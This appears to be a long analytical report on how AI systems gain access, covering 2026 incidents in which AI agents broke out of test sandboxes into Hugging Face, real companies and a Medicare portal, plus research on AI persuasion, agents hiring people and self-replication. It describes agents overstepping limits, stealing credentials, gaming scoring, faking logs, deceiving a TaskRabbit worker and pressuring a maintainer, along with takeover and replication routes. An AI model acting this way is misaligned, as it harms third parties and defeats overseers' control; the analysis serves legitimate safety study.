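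In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote later that month that OpenAI apparently didn't know until about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly. OpenAI had every reason to watch these models closely and could examine them in ways that no customer can. If a company took as long to notice a problem with an invoice agent that could send out £1 million a day, it might lose up to £7 million. But Hugging Face did notice the intrusion, and it had never agreed to try the models. The warning came from the defences of the organisation under attack, where Narayanan and Kapoor had said the main protection should be, but only after the models were already inside.

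## Gaining access by breaking into computer systems

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had no trial period in which to judge OpenAI's agents before they entered its systems. In the simple model of the two routes to access, the ability to break into computers raises *a*, the probability that a system succeeds with access it acquires. Several intrusions in 2026 give some idea of how much access AI systems can acquire this way and how long they can keep it.

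### What a system needs to break in

To break into a computer, an AI system needs a connection to other computers, time to keep trying, and enough skill for its target. An agent that can install software or read web pages has a connection, even if its operator thinks of that access as a minor convenience.

A narrow connection to the outside can be enough for an AI to gain access to other systems. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests, that had no direct internet access. Agents inside it could install software from an internal package store, which fetched packages from outside. That connection was enough because the store had flaws that nobody knew about.

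The skill a system needs to break in depends on the target. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, but the models described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) entered three organisations' systems with basic methods because their protection was weak. A system that doesn't need access to any particular computers can look for poorly defended ones.

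A break-in can yield data, machines to run programs on, and credentials such as passwords and digital keys. Credentials may matter most, because they give an intruder the same access as their owner. A company that has never used AI still has staff and software with permission to move money or change records, and an intruder can use those permissions. What an intruder could reach at a company therefore depends little on how far the company has integrated AI.

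### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model.

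OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in the package store, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours.

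The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

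Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day because it was worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began investigating an alert about unusual activity in the company's systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI therefore linked the agents to the intrusion partly through its own monitoring, which early accounts left out.

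OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several, and OpenAI's report gives the dates. Agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in May, and some had reached the internet, which an internal team noticed. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity the next day, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. The agents kept control until 5 July, after their activity had crashed the store. OpenAI blocked that way in and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

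The 19 July alert came from a further escalation, in which agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and set up connections that may have exposed part of it to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that provided the test environments, had left those environments connected to the internet.

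In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry's security software removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

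Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its account.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the code. The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour it ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the tests.

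The agents took unsanctioned actions in one of Sol's runs (about 3 per cent) and nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent). AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, so the models' rates elsewhere may be very different.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and turned to a Medicare statistics portal. There it read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs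 the events from documents released to the Australian Parliament in November.

Nobody seems to have stopped the agent. OpenAI found the intrusion by 12 August in a review of past runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

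Officials were also checking three other government systems. They later described the agent's contact with those systems as authorised access to public information, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. That description is hard to reconcile with Information Age's timeline, because one of the three systems belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, from which the agent had tried to get non-public data.

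Much less is public about Google's case. In May 2026, its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report about the Australian breach. The report doesn't name the companies or explain who noticed the access or how it ended. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April.

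On 29 July, Irregular also told OpenAI about a test in which a fictional target had the same name as a real web domain, and a configuration error had left OpenAI's models connected to the internet. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests.

The time between entry and discovery varied a great deal in the cases with known dates.

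| Intrusion | Who noticed first | Time from entry to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | PyPI's security software | About an hour |
| AISI's tests | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Within three days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Almost eight weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's cases | Anthropic, in a later review | 12 to 16 weeks |

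PyPI, AISI and Hugging Face each noticed the intrusion within three days. The other two intrusions were discovered only because a developer reviewed records of what its own agents had done. A developer can do that while the agents run on its computers, but if a system were running elsewhere, there might be no such records. Because of these delays, counts of known incidents lag months behind events, so intrusions from late 2026 may not be public yet.

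### How skilled the systems are

Incidents are a poor measure of skill because nobody knows how many attempts failed. AISI has measured it more directly with a simulated attack on a computer network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the newer version would finish at least this far ahead by chance almost one time in five, even if the two were equally good. The scores are good evidence that current models can carry out such attacks, but weaker evidence about how fast the skill is growing.

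Someone who fails against a real network can try again unless the defenders notice. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that after each failure the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good with probability q. The chance that the attacker eventually gets in is

s / (s + q(1 − s)).

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success (s = 0.3), an attacker gets in 81 per cent of the time when defenders catch one failure in ten, and 46 per cent of the time when they catch half. If s is 0.6, the attacker gets in 75 per cent of the time when defenders catch half the failures. Watching for failed attempts therefore helps a lot, though less as attackers improve. The formula assumes a single target, but an attacker who is shut out of one company can move on to the next. Anthropic's test model found one way in among about 9,000 targets, which was enough.

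OpenAI's tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, so at least one attempt had succeeded on the other 78 per cent. However, METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. If that is right, some of the correct answers must have come from unintended methods, and the 78 per cent overstates the skill that the tasks were designed to measure, though a misaligned system would have no reason to prefer the intended method.

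### Why the agents broke in

The unsolved tasks help explain the Hugging Face attack, since an agent that could do its task had little reason to look beyond it. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in.

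OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. METR, which read the agents' recorded reasoning, concludes that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. They expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify them for getting the codes improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not built such a check, and METR thinks the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

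When the attack became known, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of the work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later evidence supports the employee's claim more than Fortune's suggestion. The agents' reasoning shows no interest in damage, but it does show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages before the attack took part in it.

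METR's conclusions have limits. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They found that Sol often adopted the agents' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could study, and the scope that METR and OpenAI agreed on left out how the behaviour arose in training.

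OpenAI treats the attack as a case of misalignment. Anthropic regards its own three cases as closer to an operational failure, since it had told its models to break into something and wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. This explanation is plausible for much of what happened, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. It is least plausible for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on.

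AI agents evidently try to break into systems even outside tests that ask them to. The Australian agent was doing ordinary research, like the work many companies now give to agents, and had no instruction to attack anything, although it ran without the safeguards of a public product. OpenAI describes a similar incident in May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break out of its environment to get them.

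All of these intrusions began from access that people had given: OpenAI's package store, the internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular left open by mistake, and the one that AISI granted on purpose. This bears on the first kind of dependence in the simple model, in which delegated access makes it easier to acquire more. Removing the access would have prevented the intrusions, but slower adoption elsewhere would not have removed it, because it was in developers' and testers' own environments.

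### Which defences held

Some of Hugging Face's internal limits worked. When one GPT-5.6 agent used a server's credentials to explore the system, it could read information about that server, but its broader requests were refused, in line with the principle of least privilege. Other agents found credentials with broader rights, so the limit slowed the agents as a group but did not stop them. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never became part of the product.

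The agents took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base for the attack. The separation between Modal's customers held, and Modal confirmed that the agents never got from that environment into the platform itself. At AISI, the agents didn't try to break out of the sandbox into the institute's other systems.

Human caution also mattered. The maintainer who received the malicious code rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment. AISI warns that several cases were close calls because the outcome depended on people being watchful.

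Both companies argue that the safeguards on their public products would have prevented the intrusions. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked systems outside their task and found that the instructions and software its customers use could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These tests are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself on a kind of failure it already knew about. The results also don't cover a developer's tests of new models, which run without filters so the developer can learn what the models can do.

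OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, because agents can find the weak point in any single control. Two controls that each miss 10 per cent of attempts together let through 1 per cent if they fail independently, but up to 10 per cent if the same flaw defeats both. The package store was such a flaw, because it carried the agents' messages, gave them a route to the internet and relayed data they had taken from elsewhere.

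### What separates entry from lasting control

To keep control of a system, an intruder has to keep running and either stay hidden or survive being found. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so when many of them stopped on 12 July, the attack lost most of its organisers, and OpenAI could later shut down the rest. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had copied itself anywhere in its three cases. An AI system that depends on its developer's machines can lose everything it has gained when the developer turns it off.

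OpenAI took longer than one might expect to shut down the family of research models. It believed it had stopped all work on them by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. That was nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, even though the company had full control of its own machines and strong reason to look for any models still running.

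Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to maintain a hidden presence, since they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. To end the intrusion into its own systems, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected cluster and its database and storage. At AISI, too, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left.

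The longest that agents kept continuous control in these accounts was nine days, from 26 June to 5 July, when they ran the package store. They lost control because they overloaded it. A system that meant to keep its access would presumably have tried to avoid detection.

The agents did practise tampering with the records of their own actions, a skill that would help them hide. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents took an interest in this, and about 7 per cent of the records contained some faked entries. The faked entries it found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scoring program, never people. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

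None of the intrusions gave an AI system lasting control of a critical system. The Medicare portal published statistics and had no part in treating patients or paying doctors, and Hugging Face doesn't run critical infrastructure. To control a power grid or payment network for long, an AI system would have to keep control while the operators changed passwords, rebuilt machines and switched to manual operation.

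The agents' lack of such control is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because nothing in their recorded reasoning suggests that they wanted it. They wanted a better test score, and Hugging Face's systems were of little further use to them once they had failed to find an explanation of the scoring there. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning and thought it might be the last one people get. For it to be the last, a later system would have to want lasting access and be able to hide while getting it. The 2026 agents could get in, but they left thousands of messages describing what they were doing.

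## Gaining access through people

The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems relied heavily on credentials they had found there. An AI system that can't steal a credential might get its owner to use it on the AI's behalf. A person who acts for an AI system, knowingly or not, is a human intermediary. Intermediaries can approve a code change, sign a contract or grant a permission, even if their employers don't use AI.

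When the invoice agent could read the finance mailbox and send email but couldn't pay anyone, it could have tried to persuade the finance manager that suppliers would complain less if it made the payments itself. It might not have had to say anything false, but it would have needed some of the manager's attention and an argument that sounded right. If it had written in the finance director's name instead, the manager could have discovered the deception by phoning the real director. To pay someone for help, it would have needed money and a task that a stranger could do from a written description.

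To bargain with someone, an AI agent has to offer something they want and give them reason to expect that it will deliver. The second part is hard because nobody can sue an AI agent for breaking a promise. A threat works only if the target believes the agent can harm them, and it gives them a strong reason to tell someone. Models have used coercion in staged tests, but the targets were fictional, so the tests don't show whether a real person would give in.

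### From the sealed box to bargaining with states

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tested whether an AI confined to a text channel could talk its way out. He played the AI, and in two games he persuaded the person guarding it to release it. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what worked. In 2008 he argued that a highly intelligent system might need only one person online whom it could pay, blackmail or fool into doing laboratory work. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) listed social manipulation among the skills that would give a system strategic power, since the system could recruit supporters, win over its keepers and sway governments.

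The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more detailed account in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, AI systems first take control of the computers that run and supervise them. They can then steal money and hire people online under false pretences. Shulman doesn't think even tens of billions of dollars would buy them an army, but he thinks the money would pay for covert work.

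The larger deals would be with governments. A system could offer technology to a country that was behind in AI in return for control of buildings, workers and computers. It could build trust by first handing over something whose value the country could check, and point out that a rival might accept if the country refused. It could also threaten individual leaders. Shulman compares this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local groups hostile to the empire did most of the fighting and were later subjugated themselves. He adds that a system would need fewer allies if it could make each one much stronger.

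Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he also suggested that the AI could pose as a human group. Shulman himself says that people are quite resistant to persuasion, and he expects propaganda to be one tool among several rather than a "magic weapon".

Most of Shulman's scenario depends on its first step, in which the system has already beaten its developer's security and has technology that a state would take great risks to get. An AI agent of roughly human ability has much less to sell. It might offer a copy of its own weights, but a government that had them could run the model itself and would have little reason to keep its side of the bargain. An AI needs far less to hire or persuade individuals, and researchers can study both today.

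### Persuasion in a chat window

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to, and the typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

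| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

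The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims could persuade people without being true, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

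An advantage that comes from volume matters most when people are willing to read a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A stranger who emails a finance manager is unlikely to get it, but an assistant the manager consults every day might. Most firms that use AI use it for advice, so a misaligned system could get this attention without any permission to act. However, the people in the experiment were talking to strangers and had nobody to consult, whereas a manager can ask a trusted colleague, who may be more convincing than any chatbot.

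In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, though the difference was only about 15 pence a person.

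In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would be a serious obstacle for a system that needed loyal supporters for a year, but it would hardly matter to one that needed a manager to grant one permission, because the permission would stay in place after the manager stopped finding the argument convincing.

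### Favours and sacrifices

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They think that chance limits how well anyone can persuade, that skilled people are already close to that limit, and that extra speed would add little.

The debaters' results count against this reasoning. When arguing about policy in text, AI was much more persuasive than the best people Hackenburg and colleagues could find, apparently because it was faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about acts that require people to give something up. They had already criticised an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. A £1 donation is weaker evidence still. Their prediction also compared AI with teams of trained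 people using simple tools, whereas the debaters argued alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. The prediction therefore remains open and will be hard to test, because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into doing themselves serious harm.

Even if the prediction is right, it covers only part of the problem. Self-interest would make people hard to recruit for a crime, but it does little to stop them granting a routine favour. An engineer who resets a password for a caller, or a manager who raises a payment limit, loses nothing at that moment and may see the request as part of the job. A rule that staff must phone the supposed sender on a known number works better for such requests, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the message was.

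### The maintainer who refused

During the AISI tests, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

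AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Nearly all the public detail comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but says it intends to have METR review the case independently.

The maintainer's refusal kept the code out of the project but didn't expose the agent. A maintainer can reject a change or report a suspicious account to GitHub, where the agent made its proposal, but would have no obvious way to discover that the account belonged to an AI system under test at a government institute. AISI learned of the agent's activity from unusual traffic leaving one of its own machines. If the agent had been running somewhere that nobody monitored, it could have gone on to other projects, with each maintainer seeing only one odd proposal.

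False identities were useful here because public software projects often accept work from strangers. At a bank, the agent would first have had to pass as an employee or a supplier. Identity checks can stop such an attempt before anyone has to judge whether the request is sensible, but only if staff use them even when the request seems ordinary.

### Agents that hire people

In 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examine whether the model could gain resources for itself. In one test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker helped. The researchers operated the browser and had steered the model towards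 TaskRabbit, so the model did not hire someone unaided, as people often claim. The test did show that a model could produce a plausible lie to get help.

AI agents can now post jobs without a researcher's help on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for them to hire people. It opened in February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani as its cofounders. By the platform's count, more than 776,000 people have signed up to work, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

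Very little of the advertised work seems to get done. Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. They offered 12,049 places, because one job can ask for hundreds of workers. The paper's text implies that requesters had filled 295 of these (2.4 per cent), but one of its tables gives 0.8 per cent. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the two researchers did a small job and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The Ars Technica reporter also earned nothing in two days of work on the site.

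Headline figures for the site can therefore mislead. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure may be a count of places rather than jobs. The article describes only one completed job, in which an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, reports on an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that used the platform's unprotected internal data. The blog concludes that the excitement about agents managing human labour on a large scale was unfounded.

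Many of the employers are probably people too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that advertised real tasks, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 account names. The labels are unreliable, though. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that software had posted 99 of the 303 listings, all labelled "human". A person may have directed some of that software, and the researchers couldn't confirm any case in which an agent had hired someone against its owner's wishes.

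Workers therefore can't easily tell who is hiring them or why, and the checks mostly apply to the workers. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the tasks asked workers to prove their identity and 37 per cent asked for photographs. Employers who can't see the work need some proof that it was done. A misaligned agent would also have to pay for jobs it couldn't inspect, and the photographs and messages would leave a record.

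The completion rate is low because requesters cancel jobs, leave applicants unanswered or fail to pay. Willing workers are plentiful, as the typical listing in February had 29 applications, and the median pay was $25. An agent that had money and paid reliably would stand out and would probably find workers quickly.

### Refusals, reports and the number of helpers

A plan that needs many helpers gives more people the chance to refuse and to report it. The formula for repeated break-in attempts works here too, with p as the probability that a person agrees and r as the probability that someone who refuses reports the approach. The chance of gaining the next helper before a report is

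p / (p + r(1 − p)).

The chance of gaining k helpers before any report is the chance of gaining one before any report, raised to the power k. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of request. For a small paid job that looks innocent, 50% of people agree and 1% of refusals lead to a report. For knowing recruitment, in which the person learns that they would be helping an AI system do something its owner forbids, 5% agree and 20% of refusals lead to a report.

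| Helpers needed | Innocent-looking jobs | Knowing recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 21% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 91% | under 0.001% |

Recruiting people who know what they are helping with quickly becomes hopeless on these figures, even though the figures assume that everyone who agrees keeps quiet afterwards. Real conspiracies do better because the organisers approach people they have reason to trust. An AI system could also choose its targets, perhaps from the messages it had read, or look for people who already wanted what it was offering. Shulman's rival states and discontented factions are extreme examples of such people, since they might agree readily and have no wish to report the offer.

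In the model, one report also ends the plan, which is too strict for both kinds of request. The maintainer's challenge led AISI's agent to consider changing its name. If a worker complained to a marketplace about one strange errand, the marketplace might remove that listing and leave the others up.

Hiring people for innocent-looking jobs is harder to notice than recruiting knowing accomplices, mainly because the workers have nothing to report. Someone asked to join a plan learns that it exists and can tell the police even after refusing. To pass as a small company, however, an AI system could hire one person to receive its post, another to photograph an office for its website, and a third to phone a supplier with a list of questions. Businesses pay for all of these things every day. Each worker would see a short task and a fee, and even a careful one who asked about the purpose would probably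 get a dull and believable answer.

A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't fix problems that the instructions don't cover, so the AI has to break the work into pieces that a stranger can do without judgement. Some acts can't be divided this way. An operator asked to shut down part of a power grid knows what they are being asked to do, whatever the fee or wording, and many organisations require a second person to confirm such a request.

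Because each worker sees so little, only someone who can see many of the jobs together, such as the marketplace, the payment company or the agent's owner, can notice the pattern. If a marketplace required a named person behind every account that posts jobs, it could at least ask that person whether they had ordered the work. An owner who hadn't might then find out what the agent was doing. The check would be much less effective if the agent could recruit someone to lend it a name, or spread its jobs over several marketplaces that didn't compare records.

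## Paying for computing power and staying in operation

An AI system that hires people has to pay them and keep running long enough to use their work. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's machines at OpenAI's expense, so the company could shut them down. To survive a shutdown, a misaligned system would need a copy of its weights and hardware elsewhere to run them on. It could rent the hardware, which would require money and an account in someone's name, or take over other people's machines.

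### Getting a copy of the weights

A model normally can't read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. An agent could copy the file that holds the weights only if it had access to the computer that stores it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, and their protection depends on the developer's security and on what it lets its own agents reach, not on how quickly banks and hospitals adopt AI.

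A closed model could try to get around this by installing a different model elsewhere. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do this with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. But the new system would have Qwen's abilities and habits, and it would serve the first system's goals only as far as it followed that system's instructions.

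A misaligned AI could also leave its weights where they are and run a program elsewhere that calls the developer's model with a paid or stolen access key. People who stole such a key from METR used up AI credits worth a six-figure sum, according to the security vendor GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits*. This approach requires almost no hardware, but the developer can cancel the key or switch off the model.

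### Tests of self-replication

In 2024 METR described rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a separate kind of threat. No model could complete every step at the time, so researchers tested the steps separately. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining weights, installing a model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Some tasks are simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

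The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these groups, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought real-world success unlikely, because a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

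Scores on separate steps can make the whole task look easier than it is. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, and one try at each, would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. Some published scores also allow repeated tries, which a system caught after a failed try wouldn't get. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups when one success in ten tries counted as a pass. A model with only a 7 per cent chance on each try would reach 50 per cent that way, if the tries were independent.

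Models from mid-2025 were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping access. Using another benchmark, *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also found significant obstacles to persistent replication, including models' difficulty retaining context.

Models have become much better at installation since then. Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research told models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, got full control of the server every time but produced a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs, mostly because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. These counts exclude runs in which the model refused, which is reasonable for a test of ability, though GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

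Small open-weight models can also copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of its runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave it one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next target, and the whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The researchers made the targets easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defences, stored login details where the agent could find them, and had suitable chips. The agent also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough. They also didn't test whether a copy could survive an attempt to remove it.

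Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### What the machines would cost

Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, at $5 to $8 an hour, and for one A100, an older type, at $1 to $2. Running 100 servers with eight chips each for a month, or about 730 hours, would use 100 × 8 × 730 = 584,000 chip-hours. The table compares that fleet with the cost of keeping a single copy of a model running. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, takes up more than a terabyte. One copy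 would therefore need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would take two eight-chip servers.

| What the system rents | Chips | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $730–$1,460 |
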